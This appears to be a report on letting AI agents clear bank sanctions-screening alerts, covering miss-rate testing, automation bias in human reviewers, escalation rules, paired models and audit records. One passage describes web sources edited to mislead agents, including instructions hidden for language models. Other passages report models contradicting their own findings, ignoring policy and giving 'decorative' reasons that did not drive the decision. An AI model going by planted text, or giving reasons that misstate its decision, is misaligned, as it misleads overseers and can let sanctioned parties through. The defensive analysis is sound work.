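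Before the bank lets the agent close that kind of alert again, it should test the repaired version with new seeds of the same kind. If the agent catches all 149 of 149 new seeds, its miss rate for that kind is probably below 2%. The 149 should not include cases that developers used to fix the fault, because the agent may handle those correctly and still fail on others like them.

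## Would a human reviewer catch what the agent misses?

If an agent only recommends decisions, its mistakes do no harm when the analyst making the decision catches them. No published study appears to measure how often sanctions analysts catch such mistakes. Experiments on similar tasks suggest that people overlook many rare cases and do worse when software has already given them a wrong answer.

### The case for letting agents only recommend

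Khan takes the strictest position. In *Managing sanctions alert fatigue and strengthening Level 1 compliance controls*, an article for the Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics, Khan writes that an agent "must never auto dispose alerts or bypass human oversight" and should only gather the evidence and recommend an outcome. Khan is marketing lead at LatentBridge, a software vendor, so Khan is also describing a product.

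Accountability is one reason to have an analyst approve every clearance. The record includes the agent's recommendation and the analyst's decision, so a named person answers for each one. But an analyst who spends two minutes on each match would approve 240 clearances in an eight-hour day, and might be formally accountable for decisions the agent really made. A bank can also hold a manager responsible for the agent's settings and results.

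Legal exposure is a fairly weak reason for human review, because under strict liability a person's approval doesn't excuse a breach. Review reduces the bank's exposure only if reviewers stop payments that the agent would have let through. A careless review can make the bank's legal position worse. When a Bank of Scotland reviewer found a customer's sanctions history but misread it, OFSI treated the bank as having reasonable cause to suspect a breach from that day, and counted this as an aggravating factor.

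The case for human judgement is that a person can resolve an unclear identity by phoning the customer or asking for a better copy of a passport. OFAC was referring to this sort of hands-on research when it called human intervention critical. But an agent that closes alerts can still send a person the ones it finds unclear. Making the agent recommend-only adds human review of the alerts it considers easy.

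Khan concedes that analysts who clear hundreds of poor matches per shift start to rubber-stamp them, and expects the agent to relieve the pressure by collecting the evidence. That would save analysts time, but it wouldn't make true matches more common in their queue.

### How people miss rare targets

A full-time analyst at the invented bank who spends ten minutes on each alert handles about 10,600 a year. Without an agent, about ten of those would be true matches. If the analyst reviewed only the alerts that the agent proposed to clear, they would see a true match about once every four and a half years, or about once every eleven months if they spent two minutes on each alert.

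People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it rarely appears. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the frequency of a target in a visual search from 50% of trials to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell a target from everything else, but it made them want much more evidence before reporting one, which can cause misses. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results and more than half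 of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

In alert review, this means an analyst might notice that a customer's birth date is the listed date with day and month swapped, but want more evidence before escalating. People may also stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that searchers mentally disengage from the task.

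### Are alerts like visual searches?

An analyst compares a few fields in two records, which is easier than finding a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. The analyst also has a written policy on which differences count. These are good reasons not to use 30% as an estimate of how many true matches analysts miss.

Feedback is another difference. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, because they were repeatedly told that they were right to report nothing. Analysts rarely get such feedback on the alerts they clear, but they may get it on the ones they escalate. At the invented bank, investigators would find that 98% of the agent's escalations were false positives. That could teach analysts to escalate less, but nobody seems to have tested this.

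Checking identity documents is closer to an analyst's work. The rare case in ID checks is a mismatch, when someone presents another person's ID, whereas in watchlist screening it is a match. In both jobs the usual answer is nearly always right, so it is tempting to assume it. Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed almost 50% of mismatched faces when mismatches made up 10% of the pairs, compared with 25% when they made up half (reported in Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*).

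*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found no such drop. Its 78 participants matched faces with AI advice and no feedback, and were about as accurate overall when 5% or 10% of the pairs were mismatches as when half were. But they leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare. The 5% and 10% conditions contained only two and four mismatched pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

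Professional experience doesn't solve the problem. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photos and did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or what training they had. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) also found that security professionals failed to detect rare fake IDs.

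Sanctions analysts probably also become less willing to escalate when true matches are rare, but nobody knows by how much. Most of the search experiments had targets in 2–5% of trials, whereas a reviewer of the agent's clearances would find a true match in about 1 in 47,500.

There is very little direct evidence about how accurate analysts are. Huyut knew of no public study that measured both kinds of error in level 1 decisions made under a written policy. The enforcement cases show that alert handlers make mistakes, but not how often.

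### What wrong advice does to reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and discount evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

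| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Comparing birth dates takes less judgement than rating a mammogram, so analysts may be better at rejecting wrong advice. But the mammogram suggestions were wrong 30% of the time after the first ten, and an agent whose clearances are wrong once in 47,500 gives reviewers far less reason to doubt it.

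Wrong AI advice can mislead people even on an easy task. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the patterns where the AI gave wrong advice, participants without the AI made errors 4% of the time, compared with 35% for those with it. A warning that the AI could be wrong reduced the 35% only to 32%. The warning had more effect in a later phase, when people who had received it made errors on the same type of pattern 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not.

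Kokje and colleagues ran a test with 94 people and a real face-matching program that was about 93% accurate. When the program was wrong, people did worse than they did on average without any advice. This may be partly because the pairs the program got wrong were also harder for people.

Other studies suggest that trained staff are less likely to be misled. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of responses, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four involved experts doing tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. But Dratsch's radiologists were badly misled, even though they were also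 experts doing a familiar kind of task.

The best evidence for human review with AI help comes from the courts. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and in debt cases a reviewer must check that the creditor's papers support the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used an assistant that cited passages in the file. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. There was no sign that they found fewer of the cases they were looking for. Checking an address in a court file resembles reading an alert much more than rating a mammogram does. But these are averages, and they don't show what reviewers did when the assistant was wrong.

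### Why approval is not an independent check

In one version of Mr Volkenov's alert, the two birth dates differ only by a swapped day and month. The agent writes: "The birth dates differ, so the customer is not the listed person. Clear." The dates do differ, and the reason sounds sensible. A reviewer who starts from this note has to remember that the policy allows for a swap. They are more likely to notice the swap if they start from the two records, because they then have to classify the dates themselves.

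The agent may also choose what the reviewer sees, so a reviewer who reads only its summary can't compare the customer's name with an alias the summary leaves out. The agent can give a complete and correct analysis and still make the wrong decision, as Qwen did in most of its misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language could worsen automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

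A recommendation can still influence reviewers who are told to ignore it. Kokje and colleagues report that Fysh and Bindemann found this in a face-matching test, where the AI's answers influenced even the people told to ignore them. Mueller and colleagues found that people were less biased towards the usual answer when they saw a similarity score instead of a plain "match" or "mismatch". Kokje and colleagues showed a score alongside the verdict and found that the score didn't help when the verdict was wrong.

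The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If an analyst can approve a clearance with one click but has to fill in a form to escalate it, this design encourages clearing. The bank could require the same short note for either decision.

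A reviewer who never sees the agent's answer can still make the same mistakes. Suppose an analyst catches 87 of the invented bank's 90 easy true matches and three of its ten hard ones. The analyst catches 90% of true matches overall, but has only a 30% chance of catching each of the agent's two misses if both are hard. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that people and face-recognition software tend to find the same pairs difficult. The overlap may be smaller for alerts, since a person who knows the policy might easily spot the swapped dates that DeepSeek misread.

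A recommend-only setup also lets the analyst overrule the agent when the agent correctly escalates an alert. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, the software made no errors, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. They still overruled it often, so none matched its perfect score. At the invented bank, a reviewer who caught both of the agent's misses but wrongly cleared two of its 98 correct escalations would leave the bank no safer than the agent alone. The bank can avoid this by having level 2 review every alert the agent escalates, even if the first reviewer would clear it.

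### Four ways to use reviewers

The table uses the invented bank's figures, with reviews at $5 for ten minutes or $1 for two, and $500,000 for each miss.

| Design | Cost per year | Share of the agent's misses reviewers must catch for it to pay | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each of the 95,000 clearances | $95,000 | 9.5% | Contradictions and obvious misreadings |
| Blind review of all 95,000 | $475,000 | 47.5% | Misread names and dates, and evidence the agent left out |
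| Blind review of the 5,000 clearances based on names | $25,000 | 2.5%, if both misses are in this group | The same errors, but only in this group |
| Test each reviewer with 100 known true matches | $500 per reviewer | Does not apply | How many true matches the reviewer misses |

None of these designs will reveal a false birth date in the customer's file if the reviewer has only that file.

Approving a clearance is quick because the reviewer reads the agent's work instead of repeating it. In a blind review, the reviewer gets the two records and the policy but not the agent's answer or reason. Reviewing every clearance this way would use up the time the agent was supposed to save, so blind review makes more sense for a selected group of clearances.

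Even if the agent's answer is removed from the screen, a reviewer can guess that it was "clear" when the queue contains only cleared alerts. To prevent this, the bank could mix the 5,000 name clearances with the 5,000 alerts the agent escalated. This would cost up to another $25,000, and the escalated alerts would still go to level 2. The mixed queue would contain 100 true matches in 10,000 alerts, or 1%, which is still rare but much more common than the 1 in 2,500 among the name clearances alone. The bank could also estimate how many true matches reviewers miss by checking their answers on the 98 that the agent caught, though those may be easier than the two it cleared.

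Reviewers should also work separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together didn't work. The only method that worked was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. If reviewers became more alert and wrongly escalated an extra 1% of the 95,000 clearances, investigators would get about 950 cases on top of the usual 5,000.

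Known true matches are therefore more reliable for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having images screened twice. The bank should also avoid telling analysts they were right after every ordinary clearance, since this kind of feedback strengthened the effect in Caruso and colleagues' analysis.

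Testing a reviewer takes fewer cases than testing the agent, because showing that a reviewer catches about half of the misses requires less precision than showing that the agent's miss rate is below 2%. With 100 cases, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The cases should resemble the matches the agent misses, such as those with reordered names or small date discrepancies. To test an approval process, each case also needs a wrong recommendation to clear the match and a plausible reason, because a reviewer who catches a true match unaided may miss it after reading such a recommendation. The bank should report the results for each reviewer, given how much individual passport officers differed.

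The rate at which analysts agree with the agent is a poor substitute for this test. Khan suggests aiming for at least 80% agreement while the agent runs alongside the existing process, then tracking how often analysts override it afterwards. But a reviewer who approves everything agrees 100% of the time, and a perfect reviewer would agree almost as often, overriding only two of the invented bank's 95,000 clearances.

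### How good reviewers must be

If a miss costs $500,000, even weak reviewers can justify a quick approval step. Suppose they catch 20% of the agent's misses, about the rate at which the inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer after wrong advice. That is well above the 9.5% needed, but they would still catch only 0.4 of the two misses a year on average, so most of the bank's risk would remain. If a miss costs $100,000, they would have to catch more than 47.5%, so at 20% the step would lose money.

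Giving every clearance a full ten-minute review requires much better reviewers. Reviewers who caught 70%, as people did in the visual search with targets in 1% of trials, would meet the 47.5% threshold. Reviewers who could see the agent's answer and did only as well as the very experienced radiologists, at 45.5%, would narrowly miss it.

For most banks, blind review of a well-chosen group is likely to be better value. If blind reviewers catch 60% of the misses they see and people approving recommendations catch 20%, blind review will find more errors as long as more than a third of the agent's misses are in the chosen group. It also costs about a quarter as much, or about half with the escalated alerts mixed in. Both catch rates are assumptions, and a bank would have to measure its own before relying on either design.

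## Which alerts should an agent never close, and what record should it leave?

A bank that lets an agent close alerts can still require a person to review some of them, whatever the agent concludes. Ordinary software should enforce these rules, because a model might not follow an instruction in its prompt. In Huyut's test, DeepSeek treated small date differences as conflicts even though the policy prohibited this.

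| Send the alert to a person if | Reason | What software can look for |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has no birth date or other identifier for the customer | Only the name is left to compare | An empty field, or a placeholder such as 1 January 1900 |
| The agent would clear on the name alone, and the name may be a transliteration | Models and spelling scores both mistake variants for different names | A list entry with a name in another script |
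| The list entry is new or has changed | The bank hasn't tested the agent on it, and an old clearance may no longer hold | The date of the entry's last change |
| A listed person may own the customer, or the payment may have an illegal purpose | Comparing names can't settle either question | A company with no ownership record, or an alert on a place name |
| Two sources disagree about a fact that matters to the decision | The agent may rely on the wrong one | Different values for the same detail |
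| The decision contradicts the agent's own findings | Either the findings or the decision must be wrong | "Variant" and "minor discrepancy" followed by "clear" |

If these rules caught 10,000 of the 95,000 alerts that the hypothetical bank's agent would otherwise clear each year, reviewing them at $5 each would cost $50,000 a year. The agent would still close 85% of all alerts.

### Missing details

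In September 2026, OFAC rewrote FAQ 5, its advice on how to tell whether a match is valid. Under the older test, a match was not valid if only one of two or more names matched, such as the surname. OFAC now asks firms to weigh a partial name match together with the birth date, identification number, nationality and address. A bank that built the older test into its agent's instructions should remove it, or the agent will keep clearing alerts because only one name matched.

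The new text allows a firm to proceed if it can "reasonably determine" that the match is not valid. According to an editor's note published with the text, this implies tolerance for some risk of failure. OFAC may treat careful firms that way, but the text doesn't change strict liability. OFAC also says it does not confirm matches or false positives, so a bank can't expect the hotline to resolve a doubtful alert.

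If the birth date is missing, someone has to obtain it. The agent can draft the request to the customer or the sender's bank, and the alert can go back to the agent once the answer arrives.

### Owners and purposes

OFAC's *Featured FAQs* explain that under the 50 Percent Rule, an unlisted company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it. If one blocked person owns 30% and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the bank has to freeze the company's property.

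Indirect ownership counts too. Suppose the listed Dmitri Valkenov owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a shipping firm. The rule treats the holding company as blocked because he owns more than half of it, and its 50% stake then blocks the shipping firm. An agent could easily make the mistake of multiplying the two percentages, which gives 30% and makes the firm look safe. Ordinary software can apply the rule correctly if it has the shareholdings, but the bank often doesn't have them, and someone may need to ask for company documents.

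In FAQ 5, OFAC suggests that staff consider escalating an alert before they act if it may involve an unlisted company of this kind or a country under broad sanctions. Country alerts need this rule because an agent can correctly find that a name is not on a list and still clear a payment that sanctions prohibit. The carpet company in the M&I Bank case was not on any list, but its payments were for Iranian goods.

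### Text that the customer could have written

An agent that searches the web may find sources that someone has edited to mislead it. OpenSanctions notes that public relations firms have changed the Wikipedia pages of politicians and billionaires, and it expects someone to eventually hide an instruction to language models in a biography on a government website. The bank should therefore not let an agent clear an alert based only on text that the customer may have influenced. If a news profile gives a birth year of 1991 and a court record gives 1968, the alert should go to a person even if ten other pages repeat 1991, because they may all have copied the profile.

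The bank's own notes can also mislead an agent because staff write opinions in them. OpenSanctions gives the example of the private bank Coutts, whose leaked file on the politician Nigel Farage mixed insults with financial facts. An agent doesn't need these opinions to decide whether a customer is the person on a watchlist.

### A rule for dates and a model for names

Huyut proposes splitting the decision between ordinary software and a language model. The software compares birth dates and clears the alert if the customer's date conflicts with every date in the entry. Otherwise, the model judges only the name. The bank then clears the alert only if the model is confident that the names are different and the customer's name is not a near-transliteration of a listed one. Every other alert goes to level 2.

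Huyut did not test this arrangement, but the published errors give a rough idea of how it might perform. The software would correct the misread dates. It would also work out the decision from the findings, so Qwen could no longer call a name a variant and then clear the alert. Only the misjudged names would remain:

| Model | Wrong clearances in the test, of 1,097 | Those based on the name | Miss rate if only these remained |
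|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 11 | 1.0% |

This estimate assumes that the models would judge names the same way if they had nothing else to judge. Requiring the model to be confident might prevent some of the remaining errors, although models' stated confidence is often inaccurate.

How much work this saves depends on what counts as a near-transliteration, which Huyut doesn't define. Every alert from the fuzzy screen had a spelling score of at least 85. If the bank treated every name with such a score as doubtful, the model could never clear an alert, and investigators would see the same 298 innocent customers as under the date rule alone. If the bank accepted all of Gemma's decisions, investigators might see as few as seven innocent customers, but the 11 wrong clearances would go uncorrected.

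A bank could instead let the model clear alerts based on the name only when the list entry has no name in another script. That is easy to check, but 5,090 of the 7,103 entries in Huyut's list (72%) have one, so the model would save work on little more than a quarter of the list. The bank could reasonably start there and add one group of names at a time, after testing the model on known true matches from that group.

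Some list entries record only part of a birth date, and an entry that gives only the year 1968 can't rule out anyone born that year. The date rule should treat a placeholder for the day or month as missing information, not a conflict.

### Two models in opposed roles

OpenSanctions described a different arrangement in May 2026. A conventional matcher picks out pairs of records that may describe the same party, and two language-model systems then examine each pair. One acts as an analyst and makes a decision. The other acts as a senior reviewer and looks for reasons not to trust that decision. If the two systems disagree, a person decides.

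The models also receive written advice for each kind of list. The advice on terrorist groups warns against merging the Real IRA, the Provisional IRA and the Continuity IRA, and the advice on senior politicians warns that the CIA's list of world leaders is often out of date. A bank could give its agent similar notes, such as a list of older customer files with unreliable birth dates.

OpenSanctions uses this arrangement to merge entries from different lists, not to clear bank customers. It reports that its database now has fewer duplicate records, but it gives no error rates.

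OpenSanctions mainly wants to avoid merging two people into one, whereas the more dangerous mistake for a bank is treating one person as two. In one OpenSanctions case, two records of a Chinese politician agreed on the name, birth month and ethnicity. The analyst model recommended merging them, but the reviewer model flagged that one record listed Ningxia's delegation to the National People's Congress and the other listed Gansu's, and the pair went to a person.

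At a bank, an agent might give the same discrepancy as its reason for clearing the customer. The reviewer model would then need to look for reasons the match could still be true, such as a record that is wrong or out of date. If the bank copied a prompt designed to prevent wrong merges, both models would look for differences between the customer and the listed person, and neither would try to explain the one odd detail in a true match.

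### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose each of two models wrongly clears 2% of true matches, and the bank closes an alert only if both would clear it. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss 2% of 2% of true matches, or 0.04%. The invented bank has 1,000 true matches in ten years, so the pair would wrongly clear 0.4 of them on average.

If the second model also clears half of the 20 people whom the first one missed, the pair lets through 10 people instead of 0.4, or 25 times as many. The second model still halves the number of misses, but a bank that multiplied the two rates would expect it to prevent nearly all of them.

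Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

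The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to alerts. There is only one wrong decision on a true match, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. A bank needs to know how often both models get the same alerts wrong. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that models from two suppliers give independent opinions.

Adding more models and taking a vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A bank can make better use of minority answers by escalating an alert whenever any model objects to closing it. This would produce more unnecessary escalations, and it would not catch a true match that every model clears.

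In Huyut's test, DeepSeek mostly misread dates and Gemma mostly misread names, so pairing them might work better than pairing two models with the same weakness. Because Huyut has published all the models' outputs, a bank could count how many listed people both models cleared. It should then test the pair on its own known true matches and report the share that both models clear as the pair's miss rate.

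Those tests need answers that people have verified. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A second model that grades the agent's clearances could overrate the agent for the same reason.

### What to save

In the new FAQ 5, OFAC advises firms to keep complete and accurate records of how they investigated a possible match and what information they used to decide whether it was valid. This appears to include matches that turned out to be false. An outsider should be able to follow the decision years later, when the customer's file, the list and the software have all changed.

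The bank has to save the customer's details as the agent saw them, including any errors that staff later corrected, rather than just a link to the current file. It also has to save the full list entry and the list's date, the versions of the model, prompt and policy, the reasoning setting, and the thresholds in force. If a provider hosts the model, these records may be the only evidence left, because the provider may retire the model long before anyone asks about the alert.

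The record should label each piece of evidence and give its source. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) had a model cite such labels and list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. Ordinary software then checked that the labels existed and that dates and amounts matched the documents. Listing missing evidence is especially useful for sanctions alerts, because "no conflict found" can mean either that the agent compared two birth dates or that it had only one.

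After the evidence, the record should give the findings on the name and the date, each in its own field, and the decision. If a person is involved, it should also include their name, the time, what they looked at and what they decided. Khan recommends keeping the agent's recommendation as well as the analyst's final decision. If the bank overwrote the recommendation, it couldn't tell how often its analysts had corrected the agent, or which of the agent's correct escalations they had wrongly cleared.

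### What a written reason proves

If an agent writes "the birth dates conflict, so the customer is not the listed person", a reviewer can check whether the dates conflict but can't tell from that sentence whether they caused the decision. FTI Consulting, which favours automation, accepts that a language model's explanations may not reflect the model's logic and can vary from one run to the next. It also suggests using a language model to document decisions made by a separate statistical model, which means the explanation would come from a program that didn't make the decision.

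A bank can test a reason by taking away the evidence it cites and running the alert again. If the agent cleared Mr Volkenov because of his birth date, it should escalate him when the date is missing. If it clears him anyway, something else drove the decision. Torres and colleagues call a citation that fails this sort of test "decorative". They tried three versions of their system on synthetic money-laundering alerts:

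| Version | Cited evidence existed | Evidence contained the stated facts | Model responded properly when it lost the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| With labelled documents | 96% | 83% | 57% |
| With labelled documents and what-if tests | 98% | 88% | 76% |

In the best version, nearly every citation was real, but the model still failed to respond properly about a quarter of the time. Those alerts concerned payment patterns, so the rates may be different for name matching, but the gap between the first and last columns shows why a bank shouldn't accept a well-referenced reason as proof. A fixed date rule doesn't have this gap, because the reason for its decision is the calculation itself.

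### How long to keep it

Section 501.601 of the US sanctions regulations (eCFR, *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*) requires a full and accurate record of every transaction the regulations cover, available for at least ten years after the transaction. For blocked property, the ten years begin when the property is unblocked. The next section lets OFAC demand documents about these transactions and defines documents to include metadata, worksheets and electronic notes, so an agent's logs would very probably qualify.

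OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) doubled the retention period to match the time limit for bringing sanctions cases, which Congress had extended in April 2024. One commenter asked for more guidance on the rule's scope, but OFAC made no changes. Another pointed out that EU law requires banks to delete some customer records after five years. OFAC acknowledged the tension but did not create an exemption. It referred instead to its enforcement guidelines, which allow it to consider conflicts of law. A bank subject to both US and EU rules needs legal advice before it sets an automatic deletion date.

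The ten years run from the transaction, not from the day the agent cleared the alert. If an agent clears a customer in 2026 who makes payments until 2031 and turns out to be the listed person, the bank may have to account for the last payment until 2041. The 2026 clearance will be the main evidence of why the account was open. The safest course is to keep each clearance for ten years after the last transaction that depended on it.

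Storing the records is cheap if the agent reads only text. Huyut's alerts averaged about 700 tokens, or pieces of words, including the model's answer. That is roughly three kilobytes per alert, so ten years of the invented bank's alerts would fit in about three gigabytes. Passport scans and saved web pages would need far more space.

### One alert from start to finish

An analyst cleared Mr Volkenov's first alert because the birth dates conflicted. On 5 October 2026, the sanctions authority adds "Dmitry Volkenov" to the list entry as an alias. The bank's screening runs that night and raises a new alert, this time with a name score of 100.

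The date rule again finds a conflict. The model, which compares only the names, outputs "same". The bank's policy would allow a clearance on the date alone, but the entry has just changed, and OFAC (2015) advised firms not to let an old false-hit decision suppress an alert after such a change. The software escalates the alert and holds the customer's payments. In the morning, an investigator asks for a birth certificate in case the date in the bank's file is wrong, and the customer brings one to a branch.

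| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Alert | Raised 6 October 2026, 02:14; name score 100; alert threshold 85 |
| Customer data as seen | C1: Dmitry Volkenov, born 22 September 1991, Latvian. C2: passport scan |
| List entry as seen | L1: Dmitri Valkenov, born 4 March 1968, Russian; aliases Dmitriy Valkenov, "Dima" and Dmitry Volkenov (new); list dated 5 October 2026 |
| Versions | Date rule 3; name model 7, prompt 12, reasoning off; policy 4; escalation rules 5 |
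| Clearing threshold | None; the bank does not clear by score |
| Evidence for a match | Customer's name is identical to an alias (C1, L1) |
| Evidence against a match | Birth dates 23 years apart (C1, C2, L1); different nationality |
| Missing evidence | Place of birth in the list entry |
| Findings | Date: conflict (rule). Name: same (model) |
| Automatic decision | Escalate, 02:14; reason: list entry changed on 5 October |
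| Human action | Investigator A. Lind, 6 October, 15:40: examined birth certificate (C3), which gives 22 September 1991; cleared; payments released at 15:45 |
| Earlier decision | Cleared by an analyst on conflicting birth dates; record attached |
| Review again if | The list entry or the customer's details change |
| Keep until | At least ten years after the last transaction that relied on this clearance |

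If the entry had not changed, the date rule would have closed the alert at 02:14 without anyone seeing it. In that case, the field for human action should read "none" rather than be left blank, because an examiner who found a blank in 2034 couldn't tell whether nobody had reviewed the alert or the bank had lost the investigator's notes.
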